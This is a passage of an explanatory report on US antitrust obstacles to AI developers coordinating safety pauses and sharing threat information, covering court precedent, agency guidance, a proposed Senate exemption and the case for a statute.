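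Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much more if they sign a contract to do so. If each company separately hired the same auditor to trigger the pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products. The promises and checks that would make a pause reliable would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement.

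Developers could argue that safety justifies the delay, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI because the possible harm is much greater. Even so, the developers would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

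Sharing technical information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. Officials have pointed to a 2014 government statement that allows such sharing for cybersecurity, though Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. This distinction helps explain why AI companies seem to disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver as part of his plan to slow development, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI needed none for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those discussions appeared to be more about safety cooperation than an agreement to slow down.

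Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. As described, the Banks and Schiff proposal would let the five developers warn one another about a dangerous flaw but would not let them agree to wait six weeks.

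The antitrust agencies could clarify the law. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new guidance about collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan, but this often takes months, according to Just Security. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls that protection only partial for agreements to slow development.

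Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when their models passed specified thresholds, developers that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The same would be true of a compulsory six-week wait. A statute would also bind the poor developer, which has good reason to refuse a voluntary agreement and could use the six weeks to win customers from the companies that had signed it.
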